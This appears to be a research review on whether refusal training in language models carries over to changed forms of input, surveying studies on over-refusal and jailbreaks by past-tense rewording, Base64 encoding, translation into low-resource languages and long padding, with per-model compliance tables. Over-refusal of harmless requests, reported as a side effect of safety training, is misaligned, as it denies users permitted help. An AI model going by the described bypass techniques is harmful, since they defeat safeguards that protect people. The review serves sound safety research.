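# Which Surface Features of Inputs Must Safety Fine-Tuning Cover?

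## Refusal training and the surface features of a request

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Most of the training examples are short chat messages in English, and refusal works well on messages of that kind but less reliably when the same sort of request comes in another form. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text to learn from, and 43.9% in low-resource languages, which have little. To decide what safety data must contain, developers need to know whether refusal carries over to forms of input that the training left out or whether they have to include every form.

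### How a model learns to refuse

A language model gets nearly all of its knowledge from pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the correct token more likely. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, including text that explains how to do harm.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the stages that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies. In preference learning, raters compare several replies to one request, and developers train the model towards the kind of reply the raters prefer. With reinforcement learning, a second model learns to score replies as the raters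 would, and the algorithm uses the scores as rewards to make high-scoring replies more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. All of these methods teach refusal in the same way, by treating a refusal as the good reply to a harmful request and help as the good reply to a harmless one.

Supervised refusal training can use very few safety examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four pretrained models that had no prior instruction training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, then answered only 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets from other collections. 256 examples can't teach a model what harm is, so it must have relied on what it learned in pretraining. Refusal training therefore commonly transfers to some requests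 outside the training set, but it is unclear how far this transfer extends.

Most developers don't publish their refusal data, but the Allen Institute for AI does in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of its open models. The smaller model was pretrained on about six trillion tokens and has a context window of 65,536 tokens. For its reasoning version, the supervised stage had 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642 (4%) were safety prompts. The preference stage had 200,000 prompts, of which 11,881 (6%) were safety prompts. The list of prompts for reinforcement learning covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but has no safety category.

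The safety prompts are also short. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives token counts for the preference data used to train Olmo's chat version. Safety prompts average 53.6 tokens, and in two of the three safety collections the average is about 17. Prompts in the long-context category average 773.7 tokens. The model accepts inputs more than a thousand times longer than its typical safety prompt. Multilingual examples are in a separate category from the safety ones.

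More data would narrow this gap, but Peláez-González and colleagues argue that preference data cannot feasibly cover everything that pretraining covers. The number of possible combinations supports their argument. If inputs vary in seven ways, with ten settings each, then every request can appear in ten million forms. Going through the settings one at a time will also miss any interactions, which are failures that appear only when two or more features change together.

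### Form and content

A surface feature is a property of an input's form that can change without changing what the user is requesting. A feature value is one setting of a surface feature. For example, Swahili is a value of language, and 100,000 tokens is a value of length.

A good answer to "How do I bake a loaf of sourdough bread?" contains the same recipe however the question is presented. Someone could ask it in Swahili (language) or in Base64, which writes any text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols (encoding). It could come after a hundred pages of unrelated text (length) or as the tenth message of a conversation (turn count). It could appear in a photo of a handwritten note (modality) or in an email that the model opens with a tool during a task (tool-output framing). These are the six features at issue. A seventh is wording, as in "What are the steps for baking sourdough?"

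Now change one word: "How do I *freeze* a loaf of sourdough bread?" The form has barely moved, and the answer is completely different. So the amount of visible change tells you very little. Kim and Kim have a sharper pair, "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" They picture a prompt *x* as carrying two signals,

φ(*x*) = φ_sem(*x*) + φ_surf(*x*),

where the first term stands for what the person wants and the second for surface patterns in the words. They offer this as a way of thinking, without claiming that a network stores the two separately. Ideally refusal would depend on the first term alone. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) puts the same ideal in terms of invariance: if a change of form *T* leaves the intent alone, the model should treat *T*(*x*) as it treats *x*. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt written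 to get around refusal, succeeds when that equality breaks.

Form and content can't always be separated. "How did people bake sourdough in the 1850s?" might be an indirect request for a recipe or a question about history, and the difference matters because putting harmful requests in the past tense has got them past some models' refusals. A hundred pages of added text may be only padding, such as an unrelated novel, but if they mention a broken oven, they change what a useful answer is. Extra turns usually change the content too. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, GPT-4o at first refused in 57% of the adversarial tasks, but in more than a quarter of those it later completed the task unsafely. The later turns kept up the pressure on the model as well as making the conversation longer, so the figure doesn't separate the two effects.

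Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, rewrote 370 harmful requests in four ways and had a language model rate whether each new version still asked for the same thing. The request stayed the same in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of Chinese translations, 94.1% of versions that mixed Chinese with English, and 82.4% of versions phrased as an indirect or hypothetical question. About one in six of the indirect or hypothetical questions therefore asked for something else, often something milder, and a model that answers a milder question hasn't necessarily failed. Studies that skip this check can overstate how often a change of form defeats refusal.

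### The 2023 distinction

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) first posed the question in its present form in *Jailbroken*. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, presented them in about thirty different forms to the leading models of spring 2023, and labelled the replies by hand. They proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

The first is competing objectives. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, for instance by setting style rules that leave little room for a refusal. Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the training objective. The reward-based training of the time also penalized a model for drifting from its pretrained version, so it built in some trade-off between safety and the other goals, which a larger model would also have.

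The second, mismatched generalization, concerns surface features. It occurs when a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not. Wei and colleagues' clearest case was Base64. GPT-4 had apparently learned the encoding in pretraining, and probably nobody had thought to write refusals in it. It answered 1 of the 32 requests in plain form and 11 in the most effective Base64 variant. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered just 1 in that variant, but Wei and colleagues classed 91% of its replies as "unclear". It mostly couldn't read the request, so it was too limited to have GPT-4's weakness.

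"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" therefore calls for safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. Each new ability lets a model understand a new kind of input, so scaling it up without broadening its safety training could make it more vulnerable.

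All of this was a hypothesis, since Wei and colleagues couldn't see the closed models' training data. Their evidence was the success of prompts designed on the two principles, which is indirect. The strongest prompts combined both principles, and the best got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, so a high success rate doesn't show which failure caused it. Those models are also more than three years old. The vocabulary has lasted, and one observation is still suggestive. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seems to have trained against harmful role play, refused every role-play prompt, but other kinds of prompts still worked on it.

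Peláez-González and colleagues later added a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions that the safety data covers with too few examples. The remedy there is to add more examples of the kind already in the data, rather than the new kind that a missing feature value requires.

### Counting refusals

The usual measure of refusal training is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, which many papers call the attack success rate. On its own, this measure is easy to game, because a model can get a perfect score of zero by refusing everything.

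In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training the model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests cut its average rate of unsafe responses on broader tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. During the same training, its rate of over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests) rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Individual words seem to cause much of this. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are alarming in some settings and routine in database work. Kim and Kim's Llama model, which was very good at refusing harmful requests, answered only about 40% of harmless requests that resembled them. When they removed the stock apology from the 256 training replies but kept the explanation, the model answered 71% and 60% of requests in the two harmless sets and complied with 2% and 6% of those in the harmful sets.

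Surface features can cause a model to refuse harmless requests as well as answer harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of XSTest's harmless prompts were answered in their original form but refused in at least one rewritten form. Aziz and colleagues combine the two error rates into one number, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does a model that refuses nothing.

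Studies of refusal also need a way to decide what counts as one. Searching replies for stock phrases is easy but doesn't work. Zhou and colleagues' phrase detector marked fewer than 1% of replies as unsafe, while their judge model, a language model that reads and labels each reply, found averages of 8% to 13%. The judge agreed closely with a human annotator on 185 replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for unsafe answers (0 means chance agreement, 1 perfect agreement), and did nearly as well on Chinese replies as on English ones. But *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in seven African languages, found that judges and native speakers agree less in lower-resource languages, which makes judge models less reliable for comparing refusals across languages.

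There is a further trap, and it's the one that GPT-3.5 Turbo's "unclear" replies point to. A reply to a harmful request can be a refusal, an answer, or a failure to understand. Here are invented counts for the same 100 harmful requests in two languages:

| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 30 |
| Answered | 8 | 10 |
| Not understood | 2 | 60 |
| Compliance rate | 8% | 10% |
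| Answered, out of those understood | 8 of 98 (8%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The model refuses a third as often as before, but the compliance rate makes refusal appear to have transferred almost perfectly, because the model is now too confused to answer most of the requests it used to refuse. If the next version has better language skills but no new safety training, it could start answering those 60 requests.

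Real counts can look much like this. Akinode and colleagues label replies as jailbroken, refused or deflected, where a deflected reply misses the point of the prompt. Between English and the African languages, the share of GPT-3.5's replies that were jailbroken hardly changed, from 39.9% to 38.1%, while refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8% and deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. Among replies that weren't deflected, the jailbroken share rose from 41% to 68%. This figure is rough, because the requests a model understands may differ from the ones it doesn't, but it's surely closer to the truth than "no change". *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In lower-resource languages, the rate of harmful answers stayed about level on requests the models had understood (67.9% to 71.0%) and fell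 on requests they hadn't (63.8% to 53.7%).

The problem also occurs with other kinds of input. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) describes models that misread a combination of sound and images and were rated "safe" as a result. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) recommends publishing comprehension rates next to refusal rates, which seems like the minimum for any comparison across forms of input.

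### Two answers to test

One answer to the coverage question is that refusal depends on what a request means. If a model can recognize what a person wants in any form, and training ties refusal to that, then short English examples should be enough. Wei and colleagues note that early papers on safety training claimed it generalizes across languages. More recent support comes from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), in which models learned to stay within the limits of their authorization in tool-using tasks. They still did so when the limits were reworded, and when separate limits for each account replaced the single overall limit used in training. When the limits were widened, the models used the added authorization, so they had not just become more cautious overall. Still, rewording a permission is a smaller change than switching to a new language or a photograph.

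The other answer is that training must sample every feature, because a model learns to refuse inputs that resemble its training examples. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) offers some evidence for this. A model trained only on plainly worded requests did best of all on plain harmful requests but improved only slightly on disguised ones. Training on harmful examples without harmless ones produced over-refusal. If this answer is right, each new form must also come with harmless requests in that form, which adds to the already large amount of data needed.

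Holding out one value of a feature can distinguish the two answers. For example, a developer could leave Swahili out of refusal training and then test the model in Swahili. If refusal follows meaning, it should rise about as much in Swahili as in the trained languages, on requests the model demonstrably understands and without a jump in over-refusal. If training must sample every value, refusal in Swahili should stay roughly the same. The seven features may not all behave alike, and finding the conditions that guarantee transfer is partly a mathematical problem.

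## Tests that change the wording, the encoding or the language

In a paired test, researchers give a model the same requests in two forms and compare how often it refuses each form. One form is usually plain English, and the other changes a single feature, such as the tense or the language. Because both forms ask for the same things, a difference in refusal rates can't come from one set of requests being more harmful.

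### How to read the pairs

For each pair, the model may refuse both versions, answer both, refuse only the plain one or refuse only the changed one. Only the pairs with a mixed result carry information about the change. If the model refuses only the plain version in *b* pairs out of *n*, and only the changed version in *c* pairs, then its refusal rate falls by

(*b* − *c*) / *n*.

An average difference of zero can mean that no request's refusal rate changed, or that increases and decreases cancelled out. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 100 requests in two versions, one with an unselfish purpose and one with a self-serving purpose, and ran each version four times. The model refused 74.8% of the time when the purpose was unselfish and 76.5% when it was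 self-serving. Of the 88 pairs that the researchers could rate, 56 had the same refusal rate in both versions, 15 had a higher rate with the unselfish purpose, and 17 had a lower one. With only four replies per version, some of those 32 differences must be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 10.7 points lower with the unselfish purpose to 6.8 points higher, so a real effect of five points in either direction would fit the data.

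Tests need to apply the same change of form to harmless requests to reveal any over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark in 18 languages, pairs each of its 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same sentence structure and length. Each pair appears in every language under four kinds of linguistic alteration, for a total of 55,440 prompts.

Some surface features are easier than others to change without changing the request itself. An encoding is reversible, so decoding the message recovers the original request exactly. How well a translation preserves the request depends on the translator. Changing the tense is riskier still, because it can alter what the person is asking for.

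### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) ran the best-known test of wording in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, as questions about the past. They made 20 rewordings of each request and counted it as answered if at least one of the tested model's 20 replies was unsafe.

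Three judges labelled the replies. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as unsafe. Llama-3 70B labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the third judge was a rule-based check. Both models were given the original request, which should make them somewhat less likely to count a harmless history lesson as a failure. The compliance rates in the table come from the GPT-4 judge, except those in the last column.

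| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, Llama-3 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% | 51% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% | 50% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% | 50% |
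| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% | 56% |

The size of the effect varies a good deal with the scoring method. For GPT-4o, the rule-based check gave 73%, which falls between the results from the two judge models. But all three methods showed a rise for every model.

Llama-3 8B did best, but it was the only model run with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) written to encourage refusal. Its advantage may come from those instructions rather than its training. R2D2's developers had trained it against an attack that adds optimized strings of characters to a request. That training evidently didn't protect it against an ordinary change of grammar, although R2D2 also had the highest compliance on direct requests.

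The 20 attempts inflate these rates. If a model has probability *p* of giving an unsafe reply on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 5% and *k* at 20, this comes to 64%, so a model that refuses a certain kind of request 19 times out of 20 would count as having answered most requests of that kind. The judge's errors build up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe replies would flag at least one of 20 safe replies about a third of the time.

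With a single past-tense rewording per request, GPT-4o's compliance rate was 57%, compared with 1% for direct requests, a surprisingly large increase for such a small change in wording. This comparison is the relevant one for judging whether refusal transfers to the past tense. The 88% rate is a better guide to how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

Future-tense questions also got past refusals, but less often than past-tense ones, so an unfamiliar tense can't be the full explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models treat questions about the past as more innocent. The o1 models, which reason at length before replying, provide some support for the second explanation. Summaries of their reasoning sometimes included both a warning that a request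 might be harmful and a decision to answer because it was historical. In those cases the model detected the harmful subject but misjudged the user's intent.

That weakens the case for treating tense as purely a surface feature. Most people who ask how something was done in the past are asking about history, and a model should usually answer them. But the models gave usable instructions along with the history. The o1 models did so less often than their compliance rates suggest, because many of their replies contained only general information and some didn't meet OpenAI's own definition of a jailbreak.

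Past-tense versions nearly always worked for requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that requests in the latter group contain more telltale words, which are enough to prompt a refusal in any tense. The rewording was also less effective for very specific tasks, such as writing a poem praising a particular event. Asking how people wrote such poems is a different request from asking for one, so the two versions may not have been equivalent.

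OpenAI had put a separate filter in front of the o1 models to block harmful requests before they reached the model. The filter had much the same weakness as the models, blocking 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

### Adding the past tense to the training data

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each followed by the same short refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. They mixed in ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing too much, and varied the number of these while keeping the number of refusals at 394. The approximate counts in the second column are calculated from the percentages.

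| Refusals as a share of the data | Ordinary conversations | Compliance, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked with past-tense versions of only 50 requests. The test used 50 other requests that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have generalized from one set to the other. This result falls between the two simple answers to the coverage question. Refusal didn't extend to the past tense without past-tense examples, but some examples were enough to extend it to other requests in that tense. A developer who needs to sample each feature value may not need to sample every request with each value.

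Over-refusal rose as failures fell. The refusals themselves never changed, so the increase came from the ordinary conversations becoming scarcer. The 2% mixture looks like the best trade-off in the table because it removed about two thirds of the failures and added three points of over-refusal. Eliminating the remaining failures added another 16 points.

The experiment did not include a comparison run with 394 refusals in the present tense, so general caution might account for part of the improvement. This is a serious worry for the 30% mixture, which refused 61% of the borderline harmless requests, and a minor one for the 2% mixture. The over-refusal test used borderline requests in their usual form, so it did not check for the obvious danger that a model trained this way will start refusing innocent questions about history. The experiment also did not test the repaired model in the future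 tense, which would have shown whether examples in one tense protect against requests in another.

All ten of the original models date from 2024 or earlier, so their compliance rates are a historical record. In their 2026 tests, Zhou and colleagues found far lower rates of unsafe replies, but they used other kinds of rewriting, so the difference doesn't show how today's models handle the past tense.

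### Encodings

Encoding a request doesn't change its meaning, as rewording can, but the model may be unable to interpret the encoded text. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, Base64 requests got past GPT-4's refusals, but GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't interpret them. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote that refusal training generalizes well to "some input encodings", though they didn't test encodings themselves. If they were right, the reason might be that developers had added encoded requests to the training data, or that models had become better at connecting encoded text with its meaning.

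Safety fine-tuning cannot cover every encoding, because people can always invent new ones. Long, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, found that safety fine-tuning on one systematically altered form of language failed to carry over even to slightly different forms. If the same is true of encodings generally, training a model on Base64 would protect it against harmful requests in Base64 but in few other encodings.

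More capable models can decode more encodings, but if they reason before replying, they can also write out the decoded request in plain English, where their ordinary refusal training should apply. This defence won't be enough by itself, since the o1 models sometimes identified a past-tense request as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) similarly found that current defences are strongest against the literal text of an input and weaker against prompts that manipulate the apparent intent.

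Several recent evaluations pool encodings and other tricks into one score, or report them under a general heading such as adversarial robustness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new one for refusals under common adversarial techniques. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests about the same types of harm. A composite score helps readers choose between models. But to tell whether a model also refuses harmful requests in a particular encoding, they need the results for that encoding, results for the same requests unencoded, and some evidence that the model could decode them.

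### Languages

Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought that training does transfer across languages, which made the failure on tense more puzzling. They cited two 2024 papers in which preference training in English carried over to other languages. Tests of finished models have had more mixed results, and the early results were alarming.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used a public translation service to translate harmful English requests, then gave the translations to GPT-4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that translation into low-resource languages raised compliance from under 1% to 79%. For high-resource languages, the rate stayed below 15%, according to another review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The 79% counts a request as answered if a translation into any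 one of several low-resource languages worked, so it is inflated in the same way as the result from 20 rewordings in the tense study.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, published both kinds of figure, which makes the size of the inflation visible. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. The team classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. These are the percentages of unsafe replies:

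| Model | English | High-resource | Low-resource | Average of nine | Any language tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 14.9% | 10.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 10.2% | 6.0% | 27.3% |

Trying every language made the rate more than four times as high as the average for a single language. The average is the better measure of transfer, and it still shows a clear gap that widens for languages with less available text. In Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, the rate was 28.3% for ChatGPT and 12.7% for GPT-4. These speakers can encounter the problem just by writing in their own language, without trying to get around any safeguards.

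Deng and colleagues then put a well-known English jailbreak in front of the requests. With it, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 28.3% of the English requests and 40.7% of the translated ones. Translation added about 12 points, compared with 5 without the jailbreak, so testing translation alone would have understated its effect on GPT-4. For ChatGPT, translation added nine or ten points with or without the jailbreak. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on multilingual safety data generated by a language model lowered its average rate of unsafe replies without the jailbreak by about six points, but made it somewhat less useful.

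The gap has persisted in small open models, though not always in the same form. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two models on the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts of XSTest in English and 11 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, and the fall was statistically significant in 9 of the 11 languages. Turkish has far more text online than Bengali, so a shortage of text can't fully explain this model's failures. The other model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but its over-refusal of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% elsewhere. Some of its consistency on unsafe prompts may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse any prompt outside English.

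*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller gap between English and other languages for the same Llama model, on a different set of requests. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English and 35 to the 375 translated versions (9.3%), with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

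The researchers had to drop another 25 requests, which asked for copyrighted text. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so these requests measured its ability in Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* defines a cross-lingual safety gap as the compliance rate in a language minus the compliance rate in English. For the lyrics requests, this gap would be negative even if the model never refused.

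A much wider comparison came out in October 2026. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages, using a conditional measure:

P(unsafe reply in language *L* | safe reply in English).

The conditional compliance rate leaves out requests that the model already answered unsafely in English, because translation can't have caused those failures. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 10 of 100 requests in English and to 37 in Swahili, including the same 10. Its ordinary compliance rate in Swahili is 37%, but its conditional rate is 27 out of 90, or 30%.

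The mean conditional rates in the study ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, so a model that has handled a request safely in English may still, with substantial probability, handle it unsafely in one of these languages. Random variation can account for a little of this. If a model had a 10% chance of replying unsafely to any request in any language, 10% of its replies to translated requests would count as failures of transfer even though language made no difference. But widely deployed models rarely fail that often on plain English requests, and the measured rates are much higher than 10%.

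Translation is a bigger problem for the study. Machine translation into languages with little text can produce repetitive or garbled output. The ten models broadly agreed on which language families were riskiest, but Migone found that this shared ordering was confounded with translation quality. If a translator does badly on one language family, every model receives the same bad prompts, and they may all fail for that reason. Differences between models are harder to explain by poor translation, and they remained under all of Migone's controls. The evidence that models differ in which languages are riskiest is therefore stronger than the evidence that certain languages are inherently risky.

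The results also don't support ranking the models. Migone calculated the conditional rate in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same replies, and nine of the ten models changed rank. The choice of denominator could change the ranking in any such study. The denominator could be all the requests that a particular model handled safely in English, for instance, or only those that every model handled safely. With the first denominator, a model that is unusually careful in English is tested on more of the difficult requests, so it may look worse.

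Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier report from a company with a commercial interest in multilingual data, also found differences between language families. The most vulnerable group of models became 20 to 25 points less safe in low-resource languages, and a moderately vulnerable group became about 15 points less safe. A language's basic word order, such as whether the verb comes before the object, had no meaningful effect. Welo Data attributes the pattern to how much data exists for each family. This is plausible, but a result for one grammatical property is weak evidence for ruling out grammar.

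Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found much less of a problem in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. They translated requests into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu and tried them on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. In single messages, translation was ineffective. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Migone's result. Migone found the risk concentrated in a subset of language families, so a test of four languages could easily miss those with the highest risk, and an average over 78 languages could hide many in which a model does well. Native speakers also took part in Marx and Dunaiski's testing, which makes garbled requests less likely.

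*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The gap varied with the type of harm, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations. These results rest on human annotation, which overrode the judge model's verdict when the two disagreed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) report weaker safety outside English in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, but they warn that the usual compliance rate combines several causes of failure into one number, which hides the reason for any particular gap.

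Developers' own figures offer some reassurance about language. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on harmful requests in single messages, 97.84% of the replies were harmless, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The subject of the request mattered far more than the language. On illegal and controlled substances, the model failed more than a quarter of the time, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time. Requests about illegal substances were also the main reason Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower rate of harmless replies to single messages than Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Opus 5.5 in September.

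But all seven languages have far more text available than Yoruba or Javanese. Both accounts of refusal predict good results in widely written languages, because developers can readily include those languages in safety training and the models understand them well. The results in these seven languages therefore don't show what happens in the 78 that Migone tested.

Translated tests also can't include harms that depend on local idioms or institutions, because every request has to exist in English first. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends testing language and culture both separately and together, because a model may pass a language test but fail when the same exchange draws on local norms or authority structures. The forum, an industry body, is writing here about weapons and serious cyberattacks, for which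 a rare failure in one language could matter more than average performance.

### The unknown training data

A refusal counts as transfer only if the training left out the feature value being tested. For most finished models, nobody outside the company knows which values were left out. A model that refuses in Korean may have generalized from English or learned from thousands of Korean refusals, and a paired test gives the same result either way.

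A model's refusals are especially hard to interpret once an attack is public. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two OpenAI models with optimized character strings that other researchers had already published. The strings produced a compliance rate of 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on the later GPT-4o, as judged by Llama-3 70B. But GPT-4o complied more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo when harmful requests were reworded in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took this as a sign that developers patch known attacks while their models remain vulnerable to new ones. If a 2026 model refuses past-tense requests, that might be because its developers read about the attack and patched it.

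The cause of a failure is also unclear in languages with little text on the web. These languages tend to have less pretraining data, fewer refusals written by developers, and less reliable translators and judges. Frontier Model Forum describes lower-resource languages as the place "where safety training is weakest", and that may well be the cause of many failures. But a model trained on plenty of refusals in Yoruba could fail in the same way if it had a poor grasp of the language. The model's replies can't establish what happens inside it in these cases.

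Some refusals may come from a safety filter rather than the model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, and open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to simulate what a determined person could do with each, but it makes the results harder to use for studying refusal training. They combine the model's behaviour with that of any filter around it, and the filter may have been trained on quite different data. The o1 results were unusual in giving a separate figure for the filter.

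Andriushchenko and Flammarion's repair comes closer to identifying a cause than the other tests do, because they chose the fine-tuning data themselves. Their experiment showed that adding past-tense examples was enough to fix the failure. But only OpenAI had seen the model's earlier refusal data, so the experiment couldn't establish that a lack of such examples had caused it.

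## Tests that change the length of the input or the number of turns

Papers on long inputs and long conversations test different things. Some surround a request with unrelated text. Some spread the request, or relevant material, through a long document. Others use conversations in which earlier messages affect what the last one means. Only adding unrelated text is purely a change of form, so a drop in refusals in the other tests may have little to do with length.

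### Padding a task to 200,000 tokens

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model carries out several steps with simulated tools. The public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, and each task comes in four versions. Hadeliya and colleagues chose the easiest version, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, so that a failure would more likely come from the padding than from the task's difficulty. They padded harmless tasks the same way for comparison.

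The padding was up to 200,000 tokens long and was one of four types: random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. The random tokens and the fiction are neutral, but an article on propaganda might make a model more wary of a disinformation task, and some of the other tasks were themselves harmful. The padding went either before the task, as if left over from earlier work, or after it.

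These are the results with random tokens after the task:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 points |
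| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. In the abstract, the rate falls to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but in the results section it halves, which would leave it at about 40%.

Even the larger fall in refusal rate wouldn't mean that Grok 4 Fast was doing more harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, it couldn't complete harmless tasks, and its score on harmful tasks had dropped sharply too. If it completed almost none of the harmful tasks and refused 10% to 40%, it failed at roughly 60% to 90%, much as models often fail to understand requests in low-resource languages. The refusal rate fell largely because the model could no longer follow the tasks, so the fall is weak evidence of whether it would have refused a task it could still follow.

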